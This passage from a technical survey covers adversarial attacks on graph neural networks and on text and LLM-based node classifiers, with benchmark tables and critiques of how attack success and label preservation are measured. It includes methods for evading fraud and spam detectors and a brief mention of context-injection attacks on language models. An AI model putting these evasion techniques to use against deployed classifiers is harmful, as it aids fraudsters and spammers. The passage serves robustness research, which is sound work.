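| GRIT | Celebrity | 84% | 82% | 75% |
| SAN | Political | 86% | 86% | 83.5% |
| SAN | Celebrity | 98% | 87.5% | 91.5% |

In some cases, changing 2% of the links halved a model's accuracy. An ordinary GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers on this task. On CLUSTER, however, a set of artificial graphs in which the model has to sort nodes into six groups, the transformers resisted small attacks better than older graph networks did. Changing 1% of the links still reduced GRIT's accuracy from 79% to 44%. Most edits on CLUSTER involved the single labelled node in each group, which the model relies on to identify the group. When Foth and colleagues prohibited those edits, GRIT's accuracy fell only to 65%.

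The 91.5% overstates how well SAN resists attack on the fake-news data. Random search did more damage than the relaxed attack on celebrity news, so the relaxation must have missed harmful edits there. On another dataset, edits that Foth and colleagues computed on a GCN fooled SAN more often than the attack designed for SAN did. Using more relaxations at once did not reliably help, and Foth and colleagues suggest trying them separately.

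### Newer relaxations and a rival

In the money-laundering study, Heijmans and colleagues extended relaxation to graphs with several links between the same two nodes. Their attack gives each payment its own row in a table. The row holds the probability that the launderer redirects the payment and a set of probabilities for the new recipient. The attack then samples whole graphs within the budget. This combines the yes-or-no choice used for links with the choice among many options used for tokens.

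*Blackknife* (2026) attacks graphs with several types of node, such as authors and papers, without querying the target model. It trains a surrogate model, relaxes the yes-or-no choice of which links to change among those the node types permit, and rounds the result to a set of discrete edits.

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lets the attack change yes-or-no node features by any amount. Flipping a feature changes it by 1 or −1, so the number of flips equals the sum of the squared changes, and the attack limits that sum. It also removes the model's nonlinear functions. Together, these simplifications make the problem easy to solve. However, a limit of 100 flips then also permits 10,000 changes of 0.1, which are impossible for yes-or-no features.

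*EvA* (2025) avoids the relaxation gap by applying an evolutionary algorithm directly to sets of actual link changes, and it reports stronger attacks than recent gradient-based methods. Earlier genetic attacks on graphs had done poorly, which *EvA* attributes to careless design of their components. Since its search needs no gradients, it can also attack models with parts that are hard to relax.

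## Graphs whose nodes carry text

In a text-attributed graph, each node has a text, such as a paper's abstract, a product description or a user's profile. Nettack and Metattack treated these texts as fixed lists of word features, but many newer models process the text itself with a language model. An attacker can then edit the words, the links or both, and the damage depends on how the model combines the text with the links.

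### Three ways to combine text and links

In a GNN over text embeddings, a language model turns each node's text into an embedding, and the GNN averages each node's embedding with those of its neighbours. False links add embeddings to this average, while a change to the node's own text alters only one of them. Suppose the fraudster in the earlier example rewrites a profile so that the account's own score falls from +1 to −1. The two accomplices still score +1, so the average is (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.33 and the detector still labels the account fraudulent.

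To classify a target node with a language model, a program writes a prompt containing the node's text, the texts of some neighbours and a list of classes. A false link adds another neighbour's text to the prompt but leaves the target's own text intact. Rewriting the target's text changes the main evidence the model uses.

Some classifiers give a language model **graph tokens**. A graph encoder converts the node and its neighbourhood into vectors, and a learned projector maps these to vectors that the language model can process like token embeddings. False links change the graph tokens. A change to the target node's text can affect the model both through the graph tokens and directly, because many such models also receive that text as ordinary words.

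### Adding nodes with readable text

In node injection, the attacker adds new accounts or papers instead of changing existing ones, and chooses their features and their links to the rest of the graph.

An attacker can use a surrogate GNN's gradients to find harmful features, but then needs a text that produces them. *Intruding with Words* (2024) addresses this with an attack called WTGIA. According to *ZeroGAR*, the attack first chooses which words each new node should contain and which nodes it should link to. A language model then writes a text that includes the chosen words and avoids words that conflict with them.

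The text rarely matches the optimised features exactly. If the attack selects "crossover", "protein" and "kernel", a readable abstract needs many other words to connect them, which also change the features. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that WTGIA becomes less effective as its texts become easier to understand. In the paper's tests on Cora, WTGIA lowered a GCN's accuracy only from 85.5% to 83.9% with word-based features, and from 87.1% to 86.3% with sentence embeddings. The attack optimises word counts, so it has even less control over the result when the target uses embeddings.

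### How ZeroGAR compared thirteen models

*ZeroGAR*, a benchmark from September 2026, tests zero-shot graph models, which classify nodes in a graph they were not trained on. It covers four GNN-based models, four language models given the graph in words and five given graph tokens. Two of its eight datasets, a graph of research papers and one of Amazon products, are used only for training. The six target datasets contain research papers (Cora and Citeseer), books on Amazon (History and Child), Instagram users and Wikipedia pages (WikiCS).

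The attacker cannot query the target models. The benchmark computes its attacks on a surrogate GCN with sentence embeddings and gives the same altered graphs to all thirteen models. It uses three types of attack, each with a low, medium and high budget:

- **Links.** SGA, which uses a linear surrogate as Nettack does, changes 1, 3 or 5 links per target in Cora and Citeseer. It changes 3, 5 or 10 in History and Instagram, and 10, 20 or 30 in Child and WikiCS.
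- **Text.** The language model Qwen3.6-27B rewrites the texts of 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes.
- **Node injection.** WTGIA adds new nodes equal to roughly 1% to 5% of the existing ones on most graphs, and 3% to 12% on WikiCS.

The table shows the average relative drop in accuracy, where a fall from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% drop. The figures in brackets are attack success rates, averaged from the benchmark's results for each model.

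| Attack | GNN-based | Graph in words | Graph tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 18.37% (25%) | 3.10% (26%) | 2.45% (19%) |
| Text | 8.28% (13%) | 21.19% (40%) | 20.27% (27%) |
| Node injection | 19.22% (28%) | 0.69% (26%) | 7.01% (24%) |

The relative drops fit the way the models work. Link attacks and node injection leave the target's text intact, so they mainly harm models that average over neighbours. Text attacks do more harm to models that depend on the target's own words.

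Success rates differ much less between model types for link attacks. A drop in accuracy also reflects wrong answers that become right, which the success rate does not include. The language models' answers evidently changed both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the attack, because the benchmark sampled answers with some randomness from the four models that received the graph in words. Running these models twice on the unaltered graph would show how often their answers change by chance.

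### What the averages hide

The average accuracy loss from link attacks on graph-token models is low because gains in some models offset large losses in others. GraphGPT lost about 15% of its accuracy and GOFA about 14%, while the other three models improved by 5% to 6%. One of these three, LLaGA, classified only 14.8% of Cora papers correctly before the attack. That is about the same as random guessing among seven classes, so its improvement on Cora is not evidence of robustness.

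Relative drops can also exaggerate tiny changes. The GNN-based model OFA was 0.27% accurate on Child, so a fall to 0.18% counts as a 33% drop.

Vicuna-7B, the weakest of the models given the graph in words, lost 13.1% to link attacks. The newer Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B improved slightly, and G1, a language model trained on artificial graph problems, lost 2.3%. Under text attacks, the three newer models lost more (22% to 24%) than Vicuna (16%). *ZeroGAR* concludes that stronger language models resist false links better but are more sensitive to misleading text. This comparison includes only one weak model, and all four have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to much larger models.

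The link test is also biased towards the language models because the attack is computed on a GCN surrogate, and it should transfer best to models that process links in a similar way. A language model that resists this attack might still be vulnerable to links chosen specifically to mislead it.

The benchmark tested two defences on Cora and Citeseer against the largest link attack. One replaced the model's GNN with GNNGuard, a more robust version, and the other deleted links between nodes with dissimilar features. Neither consistently improved accuracy under attack, and GNNGuard made the GNN-based models substantially less accurate on unaltered graphs. Both defences apply fixed similarity rules to links, and these rules may not suit a graph that is new to the model.

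### Whether the rewritten texts keep their topic

The text attack has a more basic problem, which is that it may change the correct label. Its prompt instructs Qwen3.6-27B to write a new text that does not belong to the original class and differs as much as possible from the original in meaning. If the model follows these instructions, a paper about neural networks might become one about genetic algorithms. If a classifier then labels it "genetic algorithms", the benchmark counts that correct answer as an error.

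The size of the accuracy drops is consistent with the rewrites actually changing the papers' topics. On Cora, rewriting 10%, 20% and 40% of the test papers lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy by 8.4%, 18.8% and 38.8%. These drops are close to what one would expect if Llama's answer changed for every rewritten paper and no others. An attack that never queried Llama would have to be exceptionally effective to cause such drops while preserving the topics.

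*ZeroGAR* also reports results for TextFooler's word substitutions. Averaging them by model type gives a different ranking:

| Text attack | GNN-based | Graph in words | Graph tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 8.3% | 21.2% | 20.3% |
| TextFooler | 4.1% | 2.4% | 7.3% |

Under TextFooler, models given the graph in words lose the least, and stronger language models no longer appear more vulnerable, since all four lose between 1.9% and 3.1%. But TextFooler is a weak test here because the benchmark computed its substitutions on MiniLM, a small embedding model, and they transferred poorly to the thirteen targets. This version of TextFooler therefore probably understates the models' vulnerability to text, whereas the rewriting attack probably overstates it.

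A better test lets the attacker query each target and replace words with synonyms. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) did this with three graph-token models in *TrustGLM*.

### Link and text attacks on trained models

Zhang and colleagues trained each model on the graph they later attacked. Their text attacks, HLBB and TextHoaxer, need only the predicted label and search for a misclassified text that stays close to the original. The link attacks included Nettack and PRBCD, both computed on a GCN trained on the same data as the target models. The table shows accuracy before and after two of these attacks.

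| Model | Graph | No attack | Nettack (links) | TextHoaxer (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | Cora | 87.8% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| LLaGA | Pubmed | 89.0% | 56.6% | 62.8% |
| LLaGA | Products | 73.1% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| GraphPrompter | Cora | 67.7% | 60.5% | 41.5% |
| GraphPrompter | Pubmed | 94.4% | 94.1% | 72.2% |
| GraphPrompter | Products | 80.0% | 77.8% | 59.6% |
| GraphTranslator | Cora | 24.5% | 24.9% | 20.6% |
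| GraphTranslator | Pubmed | 64.1% | 64.1% | 50.7% |
| GraphTranslator | Products | 24.6% | 18.6% | 20.8% |

Word substitutions harmed all three models, so text attacks can work without changing a paper's topic. However, some replacements may have changed the text's meaning, as in other studies of synonym attacks.

The large effect of false links on LLaGA seems to contradict *ZeroGAR*, but the two studies tested the model in very different conditions. After training on Cora, LLaGA was 87.8% accurate and had learned to use the links. It arranges a sample of neighbours into a sequence and converts the sequence into graph tokens, so false neighbours take up places in it. In *ZeroGAR*'s zero-shot test on Cora, LLaGA was barely better than guessing, so false links could hardly lower its accuracy. On WikiCS it started at 41.5% and false links raised its accuracy to at least 47.9%, so low starting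 accuracy cannot fully explain the difference between the studies.

Nettack also had an advantage in the later table, because its surrogate was trained on the same labelled nodes as the targets. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many links Nettack could change, so the size of the drop is hard to compare with *ZeroGAR*'s. But the same attack, with the same surrogate, reduced GraphPrompter's performance far less than LLaGA's. Graph-token models therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on links.

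The list of classes in the prompt is another weak point. On a graph of computer products, shuffling this list lowered GraphPrompter's accuracy from 78.3% to 57.8%, and doubling its length with unrelated class names at the front lowered accuracy to 20.9%. LLaGA's accuracy fell less, from 87.4% to 81.9% with shuffling and 77.7% with the added names. Shuffling cannot change the right answer, so these errors are real. However, an outside attacker would not normally control the prompt. Training on shuffled lists raised GraphPrompter's accuracy on them to 76.3%.

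### Poisoning GNNs that use language models

Better text embeddings can make a GNN less dependent on its links. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) combined eight ways of producing embeddings with three types of GNN, and compared these 24 models with GNNs that used older features such as word counts. The attacker knew the graph, the texts and some of the labels but not the model, which Ma and colleagues trained on the altered data.

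The table shows a GCN's accuracy after Metattack changed 20% of the links, with the relative drop in brackets. TAPE uses explanations written by GPT-3.5 to help fine-tune a smaller language model, which then produces the embeddings. The last column gives results for embeddings taken directly from Llama 2.

| Graph | Older features | TAPE | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 74.6% (7.9%) | 78.0% (4.6%) | 77.4% (5.2%) |
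| Pubmed | 74.1% (14.0%) | 84.9% (8.8%) | 73.1% (16.9%) |
| Products | 63.8% (3.3%) | 84.3% (1.8%) | 81.8% (2.3%) |
| Papers from 2023 or later | 51.0% (11.6%) | 71.3% (4.2%) | 64.8% (9.4%) |

Much of TAPE's lead existed before the attack, so relative drops measure robustness more fairly. TAPE's relative drops were also smaller on all four graphs. Llama 2 embeddings were less reliable, losing more than the older features on Pubmed. Smaller language models fine-tuned for the task generally produced the most robust embeddings.

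Ma and colleagues included the graph of recent papers because language models may have learned about the older datasets during pretraining. They also deliberately trained one embedding model on varying shares of the test data. This raised the model's accuracy under attack but hardly changed the relative drop that attacks caused, which suggests that leaked test data does not explain the robustness.

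The type of GNN also affected accuracy under attack. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own embedding separate from the average of its neighbours, so false neighbours cannot dilute it as they do in a GCN. After Nettack changed five links per target in the graph of recent papers, GraphSAGE classified 77.4% of the targets correctly, compared with 67.3% for the GCN, both using TAPE embeddings.

Text poisoning did little damage, with a maximum relative drop of 7.9% for models using the older features. The larger drops in *ZeroGAR* and *TrustGLM* are compatible with this result because those studies altered the texts of the nodes that the models had to classify, while Ma and colleagues altered only the training texts.

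Combining the attacks could do more harm. On Pubmed, Metattack alone lowered the accuracy of a GCN with embeddings from E5-Large, another fine-tuned model, to 84.7%. Metattack and rewritten training texts together lowered it to 77.1%.

Ma and colleagues then tried removing links between nodes with dissimilar language-model embeddings. On Pubmed, this raised TAPE's accuracy after Metattack from 84.9% to 94.2%, slightly above its accuracy on the original graph, but on Cora it made almost no difference. The similarity threshold has to suit the graph, which may help explain why a similar rule failed in *ZeroGAR*. In both studies, the attacker did not take the defence into account.

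### Changing links and text towards the same class

Chen and colleagues designed an attack, BadGraph, that needs no access to the target model. For each target node, it has four steps:

1. Use a separate GNN to find a small set of nodes whose embeddings are very different from the target's.
2. Ask a language model which existing neighbour is most closely related to the target, and delete that link.
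3. Ask which node in the dissimilar set is least related to the target, and add a link to it.
4. Take a keyword from that node and rewrite the target's title to include it and fit the node's class.

The table shows accuracy under the full attack and under versions that change only links or only text. The GCN uses sentence embeddings, while DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024, receives a text description of the graph.

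| Graph and model | No attack | Links only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 87.1% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 56.0% |
| Cora, DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9% | 67.0% | 25.6% | 17.0% |
| Products, GCN | 87.3% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 77.6% |
| Products, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.1% | 75.2% | 60.2% | 55.8% |

Links and text reinforce each other when both point to the same class. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 56.0% when the false link and the new title came from the same node, and 63.9% when they came from different nodes.

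Rewriting a paper's title to fit another class may also change the paper's correct label. In one example from *ZeroGAR*, the attack links a paper on separating mixed signals to one on genetic programming. A title rewritten to fit genetic programming might well describe a paper on that subject. The full attack also removes a relevant citation and adds one that matches the new title, which makes the classifier's new answer more reasonable.

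The links-only results avoid this problem because the paper's text stays the same. They support *ZeroGAR*'s finding that false links do little damage to language models given the graph described in words, and here the attacker did not choose the links by attacking a surrogate GCN. But BadGraph changes only two links per target, so changing more could have a larger effect.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the attack is hard to notice because it barely changes the graph's homophily, which they measure by how similar the features of linked nodes are. When they attacked 500 nodes in a graph of research papers, the average similarity over all links fell only from 0.8184 to 0.8183. But the attack changed only 0.09% of the links, so any average over the whole graph would have stayed almost the same. As with Nettack's test of link counts, someone looking at one of the altered papers might still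 notice the changes.

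## Whether the edit leaves the right answer unchanged

If an attack rewrites a paper's title to fit another field, a classifier that changes its label may be correct. The same doubt applies to milder edits. Let $f(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives input $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the right label. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example only if

$$f(x) = g(x), \qquad f(x') \neq g(x), \qquad g(x') = g(x)$$

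A program can check the first two conditions, because the dataset supplies $g(x)$. Checking the third requires knowing the right label for a text or graph that did not exist before the attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, found that few attacks considered this condition. Asking people about every altered text is slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out, so most attacks instead limit the distance from the original, which can be measured automatically. Liu and colleagues, for example, count SEP-Attack as successful if the prediction changes while this distance stays within a limit. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark for defences, describes attacks the same way.

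### What the filters let through

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people would give it. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the replacements such attacks make. In 4,140 news texts that fooled BERT, the PWWS attack had replaced 26,600 words. Of the replacements, 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the sentence, and another 75% were synonyms only in a different sense, as "urge" would be for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

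Candidates from synonym-tuned embeddings were worse. Of the 30 words nearest to the original, on average only 1.2 were WordNet synonyms of any of its senses. These counts are strict because a word can fit a sentence without being a listed synonym, and because a program had to guess the sense of each original word.

The filters missed many bad candidates. Sentence encoders gave similar scores whether Chiang and Lee swapped in synonyms or antonyms. Word similarity separated synonyms from antonyms well, but was little better than chance at separating the right sense of a word from a wrong one. When Chiang and Lee put about four verbs per text into the wrong form, the grammar checker LanguageTool found about one error per text.

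Searching makes these gaps more harmful because an attack tries many texts until one passes the filters and fools the classifier, and that text may be one the filters wrongly accepted. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes attacking the filters directly to find out how easily they fail.

### Filters set by human judgement

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, list four requirements an attack may have to meet: keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, change few characters and avoid looking suspicious. They tested TextFooler and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. Crowd workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 to 5. Ten people rated each text.

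TextFooler's edits received an average rating of 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70, both below 4, the rating for "Agree". In one film review, an attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter filters for TextFooler. Based on ratings of word pairs, they raised the minimum similarity between the old and new words from 0.5, in the version they had tested, to 0.9. Using that limit, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity and chose 0.98, the level at which raters agreed on average that the meaning was the same. They also added a grammar checker, LanguageTool. The table shows success rates against BERT and average ratings for meaning. SNLI and MNLI test reasoning about sentence pairs.

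| Dataset | Success, original filters | Success, stricter filters | Meaning, original filters | Meaning, stricter filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The word filter mattered most. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the sentence filter raised it to 22.9% and removing the grammar checker raised it to 5.8%.

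Some of the attacks that no longer succeeded may have preserved the meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that such high thresholds also reject replacements that people consider valid. Some of the remaining attacks exposed clear errors. For example, BERT changed its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" from negative to positive when "film" became "films".

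TextFooler's reported advantage over the genetic algorithm came from its looser filters. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same filters, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's filters and 12.0% against 10.6% under the stricter ones.

TextFooler's pseudocode compares each new sentence with the previous altered version, and Hauser and colleagues traced another part of the attack's success to this. Comparing each new sentence with the original sentence instead, at the same threshold, reduced the success rate from 85% to 25% on AG's News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

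### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Hauser and colleagues also showed crowd workers individual word changes from four attacks, with a few words of context around each change. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, and a change counted as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("Somewhat Agree"). Only 24% of TextFooler's changes were valid by this measure.

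Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues considered an altered text valid only if every change in it was valid. They estimated the share of valid texts as

$$\sum_{i} p(i)\, v^{i}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of altered texts with $i$ changed words and $v$ is the share of valid changes. If $v$ is 0.24, a text passes 24% of the time with one change, 6% with two and 1.4% with three. By this estimate, about 4% of TextFooler's successes preserved the meaning, and about 1% of BAE's. Hauser and colleagues concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

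The formula treats the changes in a text as independent. If good replacements tend to occur together, more texts would pass than the formula predicts, up to 24% of those with two changes. Hauser and colleagues expect fewer to pass, because readers probably judge several changes together more harshly than each one alone. They did not ask anyone to rate whole texts, so the size of the error is unknown.

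A more basic limitation is that an edit can change a text's meaning without changing the right answer. A review that calls a film "decent" instead of "wonderful" is still positive. Morris and colleagues show that the reverse is also possible. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the right answer.

Earlier human checks were small. Lei and colleagues used five raters, and most papers that introduced word-based attacks used six or fewer. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 adults to judge film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some of them altered using nine attacks. Each participant saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time, and decided whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it.

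Participants gave the right label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals. They suspected that 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals had been altered. The table compares the four attacks that appear in both studies.

| Attack | Word changes that kept the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Reviews given the right label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Reviews suspected of alteration (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
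|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |

The attacks rank in the same order for preserving meaning as for preserving labels, but the rates are very different. Most of TextFooler's changes altered the meaning, yet readers labelled its reviews almost as accurately as the originals. Of the four attacks, BAE aroused the least suspicion but changed readers' labels the most, and its texts can read well while expressing the opposite opinion to the original.

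Readers also mislabelled 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks did not cause all the errors on altered reviews. If readers are equally reliable on both, the share $c$ of altered reviews whose right label really changed satisfies

$$0.888\,(1 - c) + 0.112\,c = 0.719$$

which gives about 22%. The same calculation gives about 43% for BAE and 4% for TextFooler. However, participants also found altered reviews less clear (2.60 against 3.44 out of 4). Some reviews may therefore have become confusing instead of changing from positive to negative.

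### Whether the reader may notice

Researchers disagree about whether an attack also has to go unnoticed. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that it does when the text is meant for people. Fake news and phishing emails must get past a filter and then convince a reader, and text that looks machine-altered may not be convincing. They conclude that existing attacks are impractical where humans are involved.

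The opposing view is that attackers only need readers to understand them. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who downloads an illegal PDF, knows that the uploader has altered it, and does not care as long as the content is intact. Yangyi Chen and colleagues titled a 2022 paper *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations Be Imperceptible?* According to *Human-Interpretable Adversarial Prompt Attack on Large Language Models with Situational Context* (2024), Chen and colleagues built a security-focused dataset and a simple rule-based attack that imitates real attackers.

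Tests on real products support this view for spam. When Salman and colleagues put visible spaces inside words, much more spam got past the apps, and recipients could still read it. The suspicion rates that Dyrmishi and colleagues report also don't show that an attack would fail. Their participants knew that a computer had altered some of the reviews and were looking for signs of it. The study did not test whether they would ignore an odd-looking message, and people often receive badly written messages from real senders.

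The requirement therefore depends on who reads the text before it does harm. If a moderator reviews it, odd wording could expose the attacker. A student who wants to fool a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while a spammer may not. In all these cases, the edit must preserve the content that matters to the attacker, so an edited threat that passes the filter but no longer reads as a threat has failed.

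### How reliable the judges are

Human ratings depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when the texts share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The researchers then added an explanation and rejected workers who gave strange answers on test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch".

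Recent studies often use a language model as the judge because it can check thousands of texts. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared such a judge with two people on 150 examples. The model and both people judged whether an altered text meant the same as the original. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The model's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, while the two people's kappa with each other was 0.63. The model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree about meaning.

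Judges do better on questions with a clear answer. In *CamoDocs* (2026), people and a language model agreed 96% of the time on whether a response contained the correct answer, which the annotators were given. This is weak evidence of how well either can judge whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

The choice of judge can also change the reported success rate. *COPEX* (2026) studied a different kind of attack, which feeds malicious content to language models through their context, and used two models to judge the same 1,892 trials. For attacks on Llama 3.2, the success rate was 74.1% when judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50.5% when judged by GPT-5.5. For attacks on Grok 4.3, the two rates differed by less than four percentage points.

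Even a fairly accurate judge can misestimate how often edits change the correct label when such changes are rare. Suppose the correct label changes in 10% of altered texts, and the judge is wrong about 10% of the changed texts and 10% of the unchanged ones. It correctly flags 9% of all texts and wrongly flags another 9%, so it reports 18%, almost twice the true share. Researchers can correct for this if they first measure the judge's error rates on texts that people have labelled carefully.

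### Why nobody can check a graph by eye

Human judges are little help with graphs, since even a careful person comparing Cora's citation network before and after an attack could not tell whether a paper's most likely field had changed. A program can check the right answer when the task is to count a graph's separate pieces, as in one of Dai and colleagues' experiments, but no program can do this when the task is to sort papers or accounts into classes.

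Statistical tests like Nettack's do not solve this problem. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple counterexample. An attacker can replace a link between two nodes of class A, $i$ and $j$, and another between two nodes of class B, $u$ and $v$, with links from $i$ to $v$ and from $u$ to $j$. Every node still has the same number of links, so Nettack's test of link counts detects no change, but both new links join nodes of different classes. Repeating the swap can turn a graph with strong homophily into one where most links join nodes of different classes.

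Gosch and colleagues instead generated artificial graphs from known rules, so they could calculate the best possible classifier and use it as $g$. Each of the 1,000 nodes belongs to one of two equally likely classes. Its features vary randomly around the average for its class, and $K$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The probability of a link between two nodes is 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they are not. A node therefore has about 3.9 links on average, 81% of them within its class, as in Cora. The best classifier picks the most likely class given the node's features, its links and the known classes of the other nodes.

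With this $g$, Gosch and colleagues define an adversarial example by the same three conditions as above. They also define the opposite error. A classifier is over-robust if its original label was right and it keeps that label after an edit has changed the right answer:

$$f(x) = g(x), \qquad g(x') \neq g(x), \qquad f(x') = g(x)$$

An ordinary robustness test counts this error as a success for the classifier.

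### A node with two links

Suppose a node has two links, both to nodes of class A, and its features favour neither class. A link to a class A node is $0.63/0.15 = 4.2$ times as likely if the node itself belongs to class A. The missing links hardly matter, because almost all pairs of nodes lack a link whatever their classes. The two links therefore make the odds about 18 to 1 in favour of class A. Each link an attacker adds to a class B node divides these odds by about 4.2.

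| New links to class B | Odds of class A | Probability of class A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 4.2 | 19% |

If a GNN switches to class B after one new link, it is wrong, because class A is still much more likely. If it switches after three, it is right, but an ordinary attack study would count the switch as a successful attack. A GNN that still predicts class A after three new links is over-robust. Nettack's usual budget, the number of existing links plus two, would allow four new links here.

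The node's own features can change this result. If $K$ is 2, the features of a typical class A node favour its class by about 7 to 1. That outweighs the net effect of three new links but not four.

### How often common budgets change the right answer

Gosch and colleagues connected each test node to nodes of the other class until they had used the whole budget, then checked whether the best classifier's answer changed. The table shows how often it did. The last row gives the accuracy of the best classifier that uses only features, which indicates how much the links matter.

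| Budget | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 14.3% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 links | 58.5% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as the node has | 75.7% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| As many as the node has, plus two | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy from features alone | 50.8% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |

Nettack's budget is therefore large enough to change the right answer for most nodes when the links matter a lot. Most of Nettack's successes could still be valid, because an attack can stop as soon as the model errs, which may happen long before it uses the full budget. Gosch and colleagues found that the same budgets also allowed many true adversarial examples.

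Over-robustness is the share of a model's measured robustness that comes from changes made after the right answer has switched. Robustness here is the number of changes each prediction withstood divided by the node's number of links, averaged over nodes. An attack could make at most as many changes as the node had links. At $K = 0.5$, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a weak attack that linked each target to nodes of the other class with similar features, and 11.4% under Nettack. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels of nodes along their links, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

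The evidence from real graphs is weaker. On Cora-ML, half of the papers with a single link kept their predicted class even after gaining more than ten false links to papers in another class. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but they cannot confirm this because nobody knows the best classifier for Cora-ML. A paper's words may be strong enough evidence of its class to justify ignoring its links.

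A fraudster who links to honest accounts is still a fraudster, but the best classifier changes its answer because it assumes that the links arose naturally and treats them as evidence of honesty. A bank that knows fraudsters add false links should trust those links less, so a model that ignores them may be doing what the bank wants. Defining the right answer as the best classifier's answer suits cases where the links help to determine the class, or where the goal is to separate avoidable errors from those that even the best classifier would make on the same data.

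### What a reported success rate measures

A success rate counts changed predictions, and its meaning depends on which other conditions the altered input must meet. Combining the studies by Hauser and colleagues and by Dyrmishi and colleagues gives a rough idea of their effect for TextFooler on short Yelp reviews, although the two studies used different models and texts.

| What counts as a success | Approximate rate |
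|---|---|
| The model's label changes | 90% |
| The right label also stays the same | 87% |
| The label changes and the reader suspects nothing | 35% |
| The label changes and every replacement keeps the meaning | 4% |

The 87% is the relevant figure for whether BERT can still recognise a positive review in odd wording. The 4% is more relevant to whether BERT fails on genuine paraphrases, though a search designed to find such paraphrases might succeed more often.

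For graphs, a high success rate can include predictions that changed because the right answer did, and a low one can include over-robust predictions, which stay the same even though the right answer changed. Comparisons between models are more reliable. In the artificial graphs, the models' ranking under strong attacks was the same whether or not Gosch and colleagues excluded edits that changed the right answer, but under weak attacks, excluding those edits could change the ranking considerably.

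## Defences and what happens when the attacker knows them

An attack's success rate also depends on the target's defences. The owner of a classifier can train it on attacked examples, clean each input before classifying it, or flag suspicious inputs for a person to check. For graphs, the owner can also change how the model combines a node's neighbours. Many of these defences work well against the attacks their designers had in mind. But researchers have often skipped the much harder test of an adaptive attack, which searches for edits that get past the defence.

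### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training replaces each training input with the worst version an attacker could make of it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{x' \in P_m(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

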